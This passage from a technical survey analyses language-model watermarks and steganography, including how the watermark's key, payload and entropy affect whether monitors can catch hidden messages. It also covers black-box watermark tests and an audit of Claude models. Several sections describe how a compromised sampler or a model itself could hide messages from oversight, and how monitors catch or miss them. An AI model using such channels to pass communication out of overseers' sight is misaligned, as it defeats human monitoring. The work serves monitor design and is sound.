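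But replies to common prompts share many phrases, so the longer list removes marks from the text that users request most. Dathathri and colleagues chose K = 1 for most of their experiments, accepting less variety between replies for better detection. A provider could choose a larger K. *SOLO* (2026) notes that a list that spans a whole batch makes the batch exactly distortion-free, and that the SynthID-Text team limited theirs to one reply because a longer list makes the watermark harder to detect.

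The largest test of SynthID-Text could not have detected this effect, because users rated one reply at a time and could not notice that it resembled replies to other people. Google sent a random share of Gemini queries to a watermarked model and compared feedback on about 20 million responses. The thumbs-up rates differed by 0.01% and the thumbs-down rates by 0.02%, and neither difference was statistically significant. This is good evidence that users do not find marked replies worse.

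### Cryptographic designs

*Undetectable Watermarks for Language Models* (Christ, Gunn and Zamir, 2023) sets a stricter standard. A tester can freely query both the original model and a second model, which is either the original or the watermarked version, and can choose each prompt after reading the earlier replies. The watermark is undetectable if no efficient tester can tell which one the second model is with more than a negligible advantage over guessing. An advantage is negligible if it shrinks faster than 1 over any polynomial in the key's length as the key gets longer.

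Their construction assumes only that one-way functions exist. A computer can evaluate these functions easily but cannot feasibly invert them, and much of modern cryptography already depends on them. The sampler begins each reply with true randomness and counts how many bits it has used. When the count passes a set level, say 128 bits, the sampler uses all the text so far as a label for the reply. From then on, it computes each random number from the key, the label and the position in the text.

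The choice between "overcast" and "grey" is random if the weather sentence comes early in the reply, but depends on the key and the label if it comes later. Two replies will almost never share an opening that contains 128 bits of randomness, so across a thousand replies with "today was cold and", each word will follow about half the time. The key holder doesn't know where the random opening ended, so they try every possible opening until one gives an unusually high score for the rest of the reply.

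This guarantee holds for any model and any prompt. To protect secrecy, the sampler leaves a reply unmarked when it involves too few free choices. Detection also takes a lot of text. The published detector requires the excess score to exceed λ√L, where λ is the security level and L is the length in bits, at about 17 bits per token. With λ = 128 and one bit of free choice per token, detection takes more than half a million tokens. Those settings make false alarms nearly impossible, and a provider that accepted a false-alarm rate of one in a million would need far less text. Christ and colleagues did not test the scheme in practice. Editing damages this watermark more than it damages SynthID-Text, because changing a single token of the opening changes the label for everything after it. A law that requires robust marks gives providers a reason to prefer short windows.

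Fairoze and colleagues hide a digital signature in the text that anyone can verify. Their sampler writes an opening normally, signs a hash of it with a private key, adds redundancy so that a few errors can be corrected, and scrambles the result so that it looks random. It then hides one bit in each following block of tokens by redrawing the block until its hash equals the required bit. Suppose the model is equally likely to write "overcast" or "grey", and the block hashes to 1 with "overcast" and 0 with "grey". If the required bit is 0, the sampler redraws until it gets "grey". Because the required bits look random, each word still appears half the time over many replies.

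The proof assumes that the signature scheme is secure and that no single continuation is too likely in any block. A block that contains little besides "Principia Mathematica" would break the second assumption, because redrawing it repeatedly would not change its hash. The redundancy repairs a limited number of such failures. Unlike the other designs, this one guarantees secrecy only against readers who lack the public key, so a monitor with that key could recognise the mark without the provider's help.

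*Watermarks for Language Models via Probabilistic Automata* (2025) presents another undetectable scheme, based on a different assumption, that a problem called sparse learning parity with noise is hard to solve. The problem is, roughly, to recover a hidden string of bits from many short equations, some of which have wrong answers.

In principle, a watermark can be both undetectable and strong. *Fundamental Limits of Statistical Watermarking for LLMs* (He, Liu and colleagues, 2026) calculates the smallest share of marked texts that any detector must miss. For a watermark that leaves the average probabilities unchanged, this share is the sum over all possible texts of max(Q(x) − α, 0), where Q(x) is the model's probability of writing text x and α is the permitted false alarm rate. If the model makes seven choices, each between two equally likely options, there are 128 possible texts with a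 probability of 0.78% each. At a false alarm rate of 1%, every term is then zero, so a perfect scheme would miss nothing. With six such choices it would have to miss 36%, and for a reply that the model gives with 99.9% probability it would miss almost 99%. These limits apply to whole texts, and the paper does not claim that a sampler working token by token can reach them. They do imply that a provider has no fundamental need to distort ordinary prose of reasonable length in order to mark it.

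### Distortion-free for one text, detectable over many

Researchers often call a watermark distortion-free if any single text has the same probability, averaged over all possible keys, as it would without the watermark. Aaronson's method and SynthID-Text both satisfy this for a single reply if the software handles repeated windows properly. Wu and colleagues call this the weak form. Their strong form requires the same equality for any number of replies taken together, and most designs don't meet it.

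The figures below follow from the formulas above, assuming that "overcast" and "grey" are the only candidates and half the vocabulary is green. The last column is for the case where two replies reach the same words with the same key, and the software no longer has a record of the first reply when it writes the second.

| Sampling method | Average over keys for a word the model gives 80% | Chance that two replies make the same even choice |
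|---|---|---|
| Ordinary sampling | 80% | 50% |
| Green list, δ = 2 | 73% | 65% |
| Aaronson's keyed sampling | 80% | 100% |
| Tournament, one round | 80% | 56% |
| Tournament, 30 rounds | 80% | over 90% |
| Christ, Gunn and Zamir | 80% | 50%, unless the replies share an opening |

A watermark that is distortion-free on average can still change the text under the provider's actual key, because the average includes keys the provider never uses. *SimpleMark* (2026) separates schemes that are distortion-free on average from schemes that stay close to the model under every key, and proves that the first kind can be far easier to detect for someone who holds the key. For example, if a model has N equally likely replies and the key picks one of them, the replies are uniform when averaged over keys, but the model always gives the same reply under any one key.

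*Analyzing and Evaluating Unbiased Language Model Watermark* (2025) proves that no detectable watermark can preserve the distribution of many replies to one prompt under a fixed key. If a watermark is detectable, then under some keys the marked text must follow a different distribution from the model's, and repeating the prompt with such a key makes the difference accumulate. Wu and colleagues similarly show that a strongly distortion-free watermark would have zero strength once keys repeat.

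These theorems are compatible with the Christ scheme because they concern exact distributions, while Christ and colleagues promise only that no efficient test will find the difference without the key. Wu and colleagues describe the scheme as using a secret key and the token's position, which fits the simple version for a single reply. The full construction also uses the random opening, which makes a repeat extremely unlikely.

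A provider could try to avoid the problem by using a new key for every reply, but the detector would then have to try every key, and each try adds a chance of a false alarm. If the false alarm rate is p for one key, it is 1 − (1 − p)^M for M keys. At 3 in 100,000 per key, a detector trying 10,000 keys would flag about 26% of unwatermarked texts.

Averaging over keys also makes detectors look more reliable than they are with many individual keys. *Are AI Watermarks Valid?* (2026) examined seven text watermarks, including green lists, Aaronson's method and SynthID-Text, and measured the false alarm rate separately for each of 1,000 keys. At a threshold that should flag 1% of unmarked text, many keys had rates far above 1%. The usual formulas give the right rate on average over keys, or under independence assumptions that real text can violate, but a provider uses one key for a long time, and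 that key may have a high false alarm rate. A developer who cites a positive detection to explain away a suspicious reply should therefore know the rate for the key in use.

### What a monitor without the key would see

The raised-baseline claim, that watermarking makes innocent text look abnormal and so hides real signals, holds only for some combinations of watermark and monitor. SynthID-Text and Aaronson's method have little effect on a monitor that judges each reply on its own, because any single reply is as likely with the watermark as without it, averaged over the possible keys. The claim is stronger for a green list, which shifts the model towards its second choices in every reply.

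Watermarks are more likely to cause false alarms in monitors that pool replies. A provider's own monitoring team may see millions of replies marked with one key, many of them answers to the same templates, so the same four-token windows will recur constantly. If two words are equally likely and a one-round tournament raises the chance of one to 75%, its count would be about four standard deviations above normal after 64 replies. If the watermark always picks the same word, ten replies might all say "overcast", whereas without a watermark ten choices would all match only about 1 time in 500. A detector that expects independent replies could raise false alarms at many such points.

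The operator can fix that detector by calibrating it on innocent replies marked with the same key, so that the baseline includes the watermark's patterns. The operator must recalibrate whenever the provider changes the key or the settings. For SynthID-Text, the settings that matter most are the number of rounds and the length of the masking history. A longer history makes the pattern across replies weaker to begin with, but it also weakens the watermark.

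Some monitoring methods would lose information even after calibration. A common way to judge how sure a model is of an answer is to sample several replies and see whether they agree. *SOLO* lists several such methods, including self-consistency, which takes the most frequent answer, and notes that they all assume independent replies. If the key pushes the samples towards the same words, agreement is weaker evidence of confidence than it appears. *SOLO* adds that earlier guarantees over several generations did not analyse how templates make replies to the same request depend on each other.

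Access to the model removes much of the ambiguity. If "overcast" follows "today was cold and" in 90% of replies, but rerunning the network gives it a probability of only 50%, the network did not cause the skew. The likely cause is then the sampler, which could be applying a harmless watermark or running on compromised serving software.

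## Mathematics of detection: when a watermark and a hidden message can be told apart

A monitor that traces an odd pattern to the sampler still has to decide whether a genuine watermark or compromised software produced it. Information theorists and cryptographers have proved limits on how well any test can tell the two apart. These limits depend on what the monitor counts as innocent text, and mandatory watermarking changes what counts as innocent.

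### Two definitions of a secure hidden message

Cachin (2000), in *An Information-Theoretic Model for Steganography*, treats the warden's task as a choice between two explanations of a letter. Either it is innocent and comes from a distribution P_C (the cover distribution), or it contains a hidden message and comes from a distribution P_S. Cachin measures how far apart the two distributions are by their relative entropy, or divergence, in bits:

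D(P_C‖P_S) = Σₓ P_C(x) log₂ [P_C(x) / P_S(x)].

A scheme is ε-secure if this number is at most ε, and perfectly secure if it is zero. With perfect security the two distributions are identical, so the warden can do no better than guess.

The value of ε limits how well any detector can perform. A warden who never raises a false alarm must miss at least a fraction 2^−ε of the letters that contain messages. Divergence adds up over independent choices, and Cachin uses a standard theorem to show that, for a fixed false alarm rate, the lowest achievable miss rate falls exponentially as the text gets longer.

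Suppose "overcast" normally makes up half of the choices between "overcast" and "grey", and a hidden message raises its share to 75%. Each choice then contributes about 0.21 bits of divergence. With ten choices, a monitor that tolerates about 1% false alarms would miss roughly three-quarters of the messages. With 100 choices, it could flag any text with 63 or more uses of "overcast", which would give a false alarm rate of 0.6% and a miss rate of 0.3%.

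Cachin warns that the definition depends on a realistic model of innocent text. If innocent text consists of random bits, a message encrypted with a one-time pad (a random key as long as the message) is perfectly secure, yet "no warden would allow the prisoners to use one-time pad encryption". A watermarking mandate relaxes that kind of rule, because the warden now requires letters whose words were chosen partly with a secret key.

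Hopper, Langford and von Ahn (2002), in *Provably Secure Steganography*, replaced the statistical distance with a test against wardens who have limited computing power. The warden sends requests to a sealed system, which either hides messages of the warden's own choosing or returns innocent text. In the 2009 journal version, Hopper, von Ahn and Langford also let the warden choose the preceding conversation and look up the probability of any innocent text. The warden's advantage is

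| Pr["hidden" given hidden messages] − Pr["hidden" given innocent text] |,

where "hidden" is the warden's verdict. A scheme is secure if this advantage is negligible for every efficient warden. *Provable Secure Steganography Based on Adaptive Dynamic Sampling* (2025) writes the same condition with a generative model as the source of innocent text. In that form it is nearly the same as the condition that Christ, Gunn and Zamir set for an undetectable watermark.

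The main theorem is that secure schemes for hiding messages exist for any source of text that keeps offering real choices, provided that one-way functions exist, as most cryptographers believe, and that the sender can sample from the source. Hopper and colleagues proved that both of these provisos are also necessary. The warden in their model already knows everything about innocent text, so better statistics on normal writing would not help a monitor defeat a well-made scheme.

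### What changes when innocent text is watermarked

Once a provider marks all its text, the monitor has to look for hidden messages against a background of marked text, and that background depends on whether the monitor has the key. Cachin considered a similar case in which prisoners may openly authenticate their letters with a secret key. Innocent letters then follow a different distribution for each key, but a warden without the key must compare a suspect letter with the average over all keys. Cachin wrote long before language models had watermarks, but the same reasoning should apply because a watermark is also a keyed proof of origin.

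By the two definitions, a distortion-free watermark does not change the divergence between innocent text and text with a hidden message when the monitor has only the text of one reply.

A green list does change how often a word appears on average. In the earlier example, it lowered one word's share from 80% to 73%. Over 500 such choices in different contexts, the word would appear about 35 fewer times than a baseline measured without the watermark predicts, a gap of nearly four standard deviations. A monitor that kept using that baseline would flag watermarked text that contains no hidden message.

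The theorem still applies when the monitor has access to the model, because it already assumes the warden knows the odds of each word, such as even odds for "overcast" and "grey" after a particular prompt. *Undetectable Steganography for Language Models* (Zamir, 2024) proves a corresponding result for language models, showing that a reply can contain an arbitrary payload that no efficient test will reveal without the secret key.

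No efficient test without a key can tell a well-made watermark from a well-made hidden message. Such a test would have to distinguish at least one of them from the model's ordinary text, which Zamir's theorem and the earlier one by Christ, Gunn and Zamir rule out. This conclusion is a short inference from the theorems. It does not show that watermarks help hide messages, because no such test could find the message in unmarked text either.

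Practical schemes do not yet fully achieve what the theory allows. *A Comprehensive Survey on Linguistic Steganography* compares six provably secure methods, four of which leave the model's distribution exactly unchanged at each step. It lists combining that property with error-free reading and little computation as an open problem. A monitor without the key may therefore still catch a careless sender, but it cannot rely on every sender making mistakes.

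For a monitor that has the watermark key, innocent text is only what the genuine sampler would write with that key. By a standard lemma in Cachin's paper, processing data can never increase the divergence between two explanations of it. Discarding the key is a form of processing, so a monitor with the key can always do at least as well as one without it. How much better it does depends on how much of the sampler's choice the watermark leaves to chance.

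### How much room a compromised sampler has left

Entropy measures that remaining choice. For options with probabilities pᵢ, it is H = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ, which gives 1 bit for a fair coin toss and 0 bits for a certain outcome. *Capacity of Steganographic Channels* (2008) shows that, under Cachin's perfect security, the most information a sender can hide per symbol equals the entropy of the innocent source. *Constructing Perfect Steganographic Systems* (2008) proves that senders can approach this limit in long texts if each symbol from the source depends on a fixed number of earlier ones.

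The limit can be applied to a compromised sampler whose monitor has the key, the model and the prompt by treating genuine marked text as the innocent source. The number of bits the sampler can hide is then limited by H(X | K), the entropy of the text X that remains once the key K is known. This application appears to be unpublished, but it only requires substituting that source into the theorem.

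In the weather sentence, unmarked sampling has the full 1 bit of entropy. In one round of SynthID-Text's tournament, if the key gives the two words different scores, their probabilities become 75% and 25%, and the entropy is 0.75 × 0.415 + 0.25 × 2 = 0.81 bits. The same calculation gives the other values.

| Sampling method | Odds once the key is known | Room for hidden bits |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary sampling | 50–50 | 1 bit |
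| Tournament, one round, scores differ | 75–25 | 0.81 bits |
| Green list with δ = 2, one word green and one red | 88–12 | 0.53 bits |
| Aaronson's keyed sampling | 100–0 | 0 bits |

Half the time, the two words have the same score in the tournament or land on the same list in the green-list scheme, and the full bit remains available for a hidden message. The average room for a message is about 0.91 bits with a one-round tournament and 0.76 with the green list. With 30 tournament rounds, the usual number for SynthID-Text, the average falls below a third of a bit.

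In a distortion-free scheme, the watermark and a hidden message share the same supply of choices. The coin toss between "overcast" and "grey" provides 1 bit. If the tournament uses 0.19 bits to agree with the key, only 0.81 remain for the message. A stronger watermark therefore leaves less room for a message that must also pass a check by someone with the key. In *Watermark Forensics for Generative Models*, Li, Gao and colleagues (2026) prove a related rule for information that a watermark carries openly. They show that a mark that identifies the user and also contains a payload must divide a single capacity between the two.

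Without the key, a monitor loses this advantage. Even under Aaronson's scheme, compromised software could then use the whole bit unnoticed.

These figures apply only to the choices that the watermark controls. Christ, Gunn and Zamir's scheme begins each reply with a truly random opening, which leaves roughly 128 bits unchecked at the settings described earlier. SynthID-Text returns to ordinary sampling when a four-token window recurs, so those choices regain their full entropy. A provider could check these choices too by recording the seeds of the ordinary random draws. Even without a watermark, a provider that records every seed can leave a compromised sampler no room to hide a message, except in the rounding differences that reruns have to tolerate. The watermark key has the advantage that the provider must keep it anyway to detect the watermark.

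A sender who accepts some risk can exceed the limit for perfect security. Hopper and colleagues proved that a warden can detect any scheme that hides more bits in a block of text than the block's min-entropy, which is −log₂ of the probability of the most likely text. For a choice between two options with probabilities of 75% and 25%, the min-entropy is 0.42 bits, about half the ordinary entropy. The warden's test compares how often one particular text appears in many samples, but the number of samples needed grows exponentially with the block's min-entropy, so the test is practical only for short blocks.

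### When the message displaces the watermark

Compromised software that needs more room can ignore the key and choose the words itself. Those choices then lack the watermark, and a monitor with the key can check for that. Suppose the software does this under Aaronson's scheme at 20 points where two words are equally likely. Its words would all agree with the key only about once in a million times. A monitor that also has the model and the prompt could flag any disagreement and, rounding aside, raise no false alarms. Its chance of missing the message would match Cachin's bound of 2^−20, since each choice adds one bit of divergence.

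A detector that returns only "marked" or "unmarked" is much less sensitive than a word-by-word check, because it was designed to find a watermark despite some editing. Suppose a reply has 200 choices between two equally likely words, and the software ignores the key at 50 of them. Aaronson's score would average 275, compared with 200 for unmarked text and 300 for fully marked text. The detector would still report a watermark, because 275 is more than five standard deviations above the average for unmarked text. The score would not look unusual either, because it is only about 1.6 standard deviations below the average for marked text. A word-by-word check would find about 25 words that disagree with the key, while the genuine sampler would produce almost none.

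Watermark detection therefore can't establish whether a reply contains a hidden message. Besides editing and unusual sampler settings, a missing watermark can have other innocent causes. *Robust Text Watermarking for Large Language Models via Dual Semantic Embeddings* notes that people who run a model on their own hardware can typically turn off a watermark that the software adds during generation. This applies to open-weight models but not to a model that only its provider runs.

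Some watermarks are designed to be absent where the model has few choices about what to write. Christ and Gunn (2024), in *Pseudorandom Error-Correcting Codes*, guarantee that their mark appears only in text with enough entropy. *Black-Box Detection of Language Model Watermarks* (2024) describes variants that switch the mark off after predictable passages, because outsiders can most easily notice it there. A watermark that is better hidden from outsiders may therefore have more gaps that are unrelated to any secret message.

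If hidden messages are much rarer than innocent replies with no detectable watermark, most missing watermarks will be false alarms. Suppose one in a thousand innocent replies has no detectable watermark, and one reply in a million contains a hidden message that displaced the watermark. About 999 of every 1,000 replies with missing watermarks would then be innocent. These rates are illustrative, since nobody has published real ones, but they show why a missing watermark is better treated as a reason to investigate than as proof of a hidden message.

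The signal is strongest when the provider checks replies as they leave its servers, because no user has edited the text yet and the provider knows which model and settings produced it. The provider can also rerun the model to count the free choices in the reply and work out whether a watermark should be detectable. The check has to run on separate machines, because software that had taken over the sampler could otherwise falsely report that the reply had passed.

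### When the model itself is the sender

None of this does much to expose a model that sends messages through its own probabilities, for example by raising "overcast" from 50% to 90%. The sampler applies the watermark correctly to the altered probabilities, so the word agrees with the key and a rerun shows no discrepancy.

A distortion-free watermark neither helps nor hinders such a model within a single reply. "Overcast" appears with a probability of 90% with or without the watermark, averaged over keys that the model doesn't know. A green list would interfere somewhat. If only "grey" were green, the probability of "overcast" would fall to 55%, and if only "overcast" were green, it would rise to 98%. The average over all keys is 83%, so the recipient would get a noisier message. These figures are inferred from the watermarks' formulas, not from tests on misaligned models.

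The proofs that perfect hiding is possible do not cover this sender, because they assume that whoever hides the message also controls which text comes out. The network only sets the odds. Anyone who reruns it can see that they are 90–10, but it is hard to tell whether 90–10 is abnormal.

A monitor that doesn't know the benign odds cannot judge how suspicious a text is, because the divergence in Cachin's formula depends heavily on them. If the benign odds are 50–50, each choice made at 90–10 provides 0.74 bits of divergence, and a monitor would need few such choices. If the benign odds are 85–15, each choice provides 0.018 bits, about 40 times less.

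Anwar and colleagues proposed the steganographic gap because there is a lack of trustworthy benign samples of written reasoning. They note that current practice relies on informal signs, such as whether another model finds the reasoning illegible or suspicious. These signs can raise false alarms, and they can miss hidden messages, which can look entirely normal.

A provider might instead compare the network with an earlier version of the same model or with another model it trusts, although normal behaviour varies between models. The watermark doesn't affect this comparison if the monitor reads the probabilities directly from the network rather than estimating them from many replies.

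### Can the watermark carry the message?

The carrier claim, that the watermark's own mechanism could carry a secret message, has a sound mathematical basis. An undetectable watermark replaces some of the sampler's random numbers with numbers that only the key holder can tell from random ones. These numbers can encode a fixed sign for "marked" or a longer hidden message. As long as they look random to anyone without the key, neither can be detected from the text without it.

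Christ and Gunn introduce pseudorandom codes, which survive errors but look random without the decoding key. A code with only one possible message gives an undetectable watermark, and encoding a longer message with the same technique gives steganography. Zamir's result likewise extends the undetectable watermark by Christ, Gunn and Zamir. Lin and colleagues show that the publicly verifiable watermark by Fairoze and colleagues implicitly contains a steganographic scheme that works on blocks of text. The link between watermarking and steganography is older than language models. *Perfectly Secure Steganography* derived its steganographic codes from watermarking codes.

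Software that controls the sampler could use the same mathematical methods to hide messages without a watermark, so the shared mathematics does not give an attacker a new ability. The watermark helps an attacker only if its legitimate operation allows variation that could carry a message and that a monitor with the key would accept.

*Watermarking Language Models for Many Adaptive Users* (Cohen, Hoover and Schoenbach, 2024) proves that any sufficiently robust, undetectable yes-or-no watermark can be turned into one that carries a message of many bits and is still undetectable. A yes-or-no design therefore can't be assumed harmless on the grounds that it has no place for a message. But the construction requires more than one key, so the reply would fail a check by a monitor that expected one particular key. A yes-or-no watermark with a single key leaves little room for a hidden message if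 it determines nearly every word choice.

The more keys a detector accepts, the more information the choice of key can carry. If a provider uses 1,024 keys and its detector accepts any of them, that choice could convey up to 10 bits per reply without failing the check. A record of which key belonged to which reply would remove that freedom. This is an inference from counting the keys, and it gives providers that change keys often a reason to log the changes.

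### Why a payload is riskier than a yes-or-no mark

Providers may want a watermark to carry more information than the fact that a machine wrote the text. *StealthInk* (2025) argues that detection alone does not prevent misuse, and that a watermark should carry several bits so that investigators can trace a text to its source. Cohen and colleagues give the example of a bot that runs romance scams. Detecting and banning the bot on one platform achieves little because the scammer can move to another. A watermark that identified the scammer's account would let the model's provider cut off access.

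Li and colleagues calculate how much text a watermark needs to carry a payload if it leaves the model's distribution intact. A payload of ℓ bits needs about ℓ/h tokens, where h is the average entropy per token in bits. To identify one of N users, with a probability of at most δ of naming an innocent one, the watermark needs about (log₂ N + log₂ 1/δ)/h tokens. For a million users and an error probability of one in a thousand, the numerator is about 30 bits, so text with half a bit of entropy per token would need to be about 60 tokens long. The result assumes that nobody has edited the text, and how many tokens edited text would need is still unknown.

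*Covert Multi-bit LLM Watermarking* (Guo, Kann et al., 2026) proves how large a payload can be while the text stays statistically close to the model's own. The theorem concerns models that work on several tokens at once. In the paper's simplest example, each token is an even choice between two words, and the watermark carries about 0.5 bits per token. This is half the entropy of the choice, because whoever reads the watermark doesn't know which two words the model was choosing between. A 200-token text of such choices could carry about 100 bits. Real prose would carry fewer, since many of its words are nearly certain.

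A watermark that carries a payload is harder to monitor than a yes-or-no mark. If the watermark has one key and no payload, the monitor can work out what the genuine sampler should have written. A 20-bit payload allows about a million valid variants, one for each possible payload. Compromised software could put its own message in the payload and still produce a valid watermark, so a monitor that checks only validity would find nothing wrong. The watermarking literature has no theorem on this risk, but it follows from the same entropy calculation as before, because an unknown payload adds its own entropy back to the text.

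The risk largely disappears if the monitor knows what the payload should be. When the field is supposed to contain an account number or a date, the provider can detect any other content by comparing the field with its own records. A random serial number or an encrypted field is harder to check because almost any string of bits looks acceptable, so the provider would have to store the intended value for each reply. The Code requires signatories to include additional watermark information in detection results, which would reveal the bits but not whether they were correct.

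Making a watermark robust to editing limits the length of the message it can carry. Cohen and colleagues prove that their longer messages survive editing if enough blocks of the original text remain, and the number needed grows in proportion to the message's length. European law calls for robust marks, so the payload in an ordinary reply would probably be small. It could still carry a short signal, and many replies together could carry a longer message.

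## Experiments on detectors that see only the text

A monitor without the watermark key or access to the model's internals can send the model many prompts and test whether the replies carry a watermark. It can also estimate whether a single text hides a message. Researchers have built detectors for both tasks, but in separate lines of work. The watermark tests show how easily outsiders can detect a real watermark, which bears on whether it could disturb a search for hidden messages. Researchers have so far tested the hidden-message detectors only on text without watermarks.

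### Tests for an unknown watermark

Four researchers at ETH Zurich developed the first rigorous tests for detecting a watermark without its key. *Black-Box Detection of Language Model Watermarks* describes three of them, each for a different family of designs. The test for green lists asks a model to complete a sentence such as "I bought 3 3 3" with one of four fruits. It combines ten sentence openings with nine digits and repeats each combination 100 times, for about 9,000 queries. If a digit shifts the choice of fruit in the same direction after every opening, the model probably has a watermark seeded by the preceding tokens.

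The second test sends one prompt 1,000 times and counts duplicate replies, because some watermarks cycle through a fixed list of random numbers and eventually repeat. The third test uses only 150 queries to compare how a model chooses between two fruits when a phrase is new and when it has already come up, because some watermarks switch off for repeated phrases. At late-2024 prices, the first test cost less than $3, the second about 30 cents and the third about 10 cents.

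The researchers checked the tests' error rates on seven open models. At a threshold meant to give 5% false alarms, the tests flagged unmarked models in 0% to 10% of repetitions. The green-list test found most green lists every time, but it succeeded only 54% of the time in one setting on Llama 2 13B and never in two of the eight settings on Qwen2-7B. The tests found no evidence of a watermark on GPT-4, Claude 3 or Gemini 1.0 Pro. Those models are now obsolete, and the result doesn't apply to the watermarks that providers introduced in 2026.

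A later addition to the same work found that the green-list test also detected SynthID-Text on the open model Gemma-7B. SynthID-Text works differently from a green-list watermark, but it also favours certain words after certain contexts, so the test could detect it if the tester matched the context length exactly. The test found no watermark in Google's developer API for Gemini 1.5 Flash, which was consistent with Google DeepMind's statements at the time about where it used SynthID-Text. The Gemini web app was supposedly watermarked, but the researchers did not test it because they would have had to enter the prompts by hand.

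In *Can Watermarked LLMs be Identified by Users via Crafted Prompts?*, Liu, Guan and colleagues (2024) replaced the separate tests with a single procedure. They asked a model to write a meaningless string before answering a question, which fixed the watermark's random numbers. They then changed the string and checked whether the answers to two similar questions shifted in the same way. On small open models without a watermark, the similarity between the shifts was 0.02 to 0.05, where 1 is a perfect match. With watermarks that depend on the preceding tokens, it was at least 0.33, and with Aaronson's method it reached about 0.9. Watermarks that use a fixed list of random numbers required a different prompt.

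Liu and colleagues also found that a provider can make its watermark harder to spot by choosing at random among several keys, though this slightly weakens detection.

### The audit of Claude

Anthropic's public list of watermarked models allowed such a test on a commercial system whose provider had confirmed the watermark. Desyatirikov (2026) applied the green-list test to Claude Fable 5.1 in September and reported the results in *Watermark Claims Under Test*. Ten versions of the test detected no watermark, although the same test easily detected SynthID-Text on a small open model.

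An experiment on the open model points to one possible reason. SynthID-Text leaves repeated phrases unmarked, and the published code looks for repeats only among phrases the model itself has written. Desyatirikov changed the code to include phrases in the prompt. The test makes the model copy its digits from the prompt, so the watermark now switched off at the word the test measures but stayed active elsewhere, and the test could no longer detect it. It is unknown whether Anthropic's software also checks the prompt for repeats.

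Desyatirikov therefore designed a test in which the model has to write the context itself. The model sees a forty-digit number with spaces between the digits, and must write it without spaces and then pick plums, limes, dates or kiwis. The nine versions of the number differ only in the last digit. On Fable, the share of its most frequent choice varied by 57 percentage points across the final digits, after an adjustment for differences between sentence openings. On Haiku 4.5 and Sonnet 5, which Anthropic had not yet watermarked, it varied by 7 and 12 points.

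This result was inconclusive by the rule Desyatirikov had set in advance. Fable refused 44% of the requests, and it refused more often for some final digits than for others, which could have created a pattern by itself. An unmarked open model, Qwen3-8B, also varied by 59 points on the same task because it associated certain digits with certain fruits.

Better evidence came in November, after Anthropic had listed both comparison models as watermarked. On the same prompts, and with no refusals, Sonnet 5's choices now varied by 47 points instead of 12. The digits that moved its choices largely matched those that moved Fable's (correlation 0.86). Two newer watermarked models, Sonnet 5.5 and Haiku 5.5, showed similar patterns. Haiku 4.5 barely changed, and the reason is unclear. Desyatirikov considers a watermark with keys shared between models the most plausible explanation, but leaves the planned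 verdict on Fable as inconclusive.

The change in Sonnet 5 between September and November is the most persuasive part of the audit, because a built-in bias toward certain digits should not appear in that time unless Anthropic changed the model in some other way. If a watermark caused the change, then a watermark now in commercial use leaves a pattern across replies that outsiders can measure. Such a pattern is mathematically expected with a fixed key, and it supports the claim that watermarks raise the baseline for monitors that pool many replies. If several models share a key, one set of watermarked samples might also help calibrate monitors for all of them.

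The pattern is still hard to find. The test on Sonnet 5 took 2,304 replies to controlled prompts, and ordinary traffic seldom repeats a context so closely. In the experiments on the open model, a one-round tournament mostly went undetected even with 1,000 samples for each combination of opening and digit, while two rounds were enough for detection in every trial with ten samples. A negative result therefore rules out little unless the tester knows the watermark's strength.

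### Detectors trained on marked samples

An outsider who can collect marked and unmarked samples from the same model does not need such elaborate prompts. In *Rethinking LLM Watermark Detection in Black-Box Settings*, Wang, Ren and colleagues (2026) consider an independent auditor. The provider can switch the watermark on and off for this auditor without disclosing the key or the method. The auditor trains a small language model on paired samples from about 6,000 prompts, then judges a suspect text by comparing it with 16 fresh marked samples and 16 unmarked ones.

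Wang and colleagues measure a detector's success by the chance that it scores a marked text higher than an unmarked one, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. That chance was above 0.99 for standard green lists and 0.90 to 0.96 for SynthID-Text. At the thresholds they report for SynthID-Text, the detector found 86% to 91% of marked texts and wrongly flagged 7% to 22% of unmarked ones.

This is consistent with SynthID-Text being distortion-free on average over keys, because the auditor's samples were presumably all watermarked with the same key. A detector trained on enough of them can learn some of the patterns that key produces without knowing the key.

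The same could happen by accident to a detector of hidden messages. If its training data contained watermarked texts with messages and unwatermarked texts without them, it might learn to recognise the watermark. It would then flag innocent watermarked replies, and its developers might not notice until they tested it on such replies.

### How researchers train and score steganalysis detectors

*A Comprehensive Survey on Linguistic Steganography* covers 60 neural-network detectors of hidden messages. Each computes a score for a text and flags the text if the score reaches a threshold. Researchers train the detectors on examples with and without messages. They usually take the examples without messages from a public collection of sentences, then create the others by giving the openings of those sentences to a program that completes them with a hidden message.

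The three most common collections in evaluations of the 60 detectors are tweets (used for 46), IMDB film reviews (43) and news articles (31). They date from 2009 to 2017, before language models had watermarks. According to the survey, they remain the only widely adopted benchmarks, although they no longer reflect the text people write or the ways models generate it.

For AI oversight, this procedure has a more serious flaw than the age of the data. People wrote the innocent sentences, while a language model wrote the ones with messages. A detector can therefore score well by recognising machine-written text rather than hidden messages. A monitor of an AI system reads only machine-written text, so such a detector might flag most of it. To be useful, a detector would have to be trained on innocent replies from the model it monitors, and those replies may now be watermarked.

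The usual scores are accuracy, precision (the share of flagged texts that contain messages), recall (the share of messages found) and F1, which combines precision and recall. The survey points out that these scores suit test sets in which texts with and without messages are about equally common. A detector that misclassifies 5% of each kind scores 95% on all four when the test set is evenly split. Its precision would be far lower in real traffic, where hidden messages are presumably rare.

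Newer detectors use large language models. One method in the survey puts up to 32 labelled examples in a prompt and asks ChatGPT to classify a new sentence, without any training. Tang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Linguistic Steganalysis via LLMs*, built a detector with two modes. In one, the model generates a written explanation of whether a text hides a message. In the other, it processes the text once, and a small added layer turns its internal features into a probability. This second mode takes much less time to train. They report that the detector finds well-concealed messages better than earlier methods. But the five detectors that researchers most often use to test new hiding methods date from 2019 and 2020, so many published claims about undetectable messages rest on tests against weak detectors.

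Language models may also find crude marks without special training. *Security and Detectability Analysis of Unicode Text Watermarking Methods* (2025) tested six models on ten methods that mark text with unusual characters. The models could tell marked text from unmarked text but struggled to read the mark. The test used one input text and a single run, and unusual characters are easier to detect than a pattern in word choice.

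No published experiment appears to have run a steganalysis detector on watermarked text. The closest work is on detectors that distinguish watermarked from unwatermarked output. *A Unified Detection Framework for AI-Related Content and Artifacts* (2026) tested this with the open model OPT-1.3B and two keyed sampling methods. Tests designed for a known watermark performed best when the text carried that watermark, but their performance may drop substantially when the watermarking rule is unknown. A monitor would therefore benefit from knowing which method a provider uses, even without the key.

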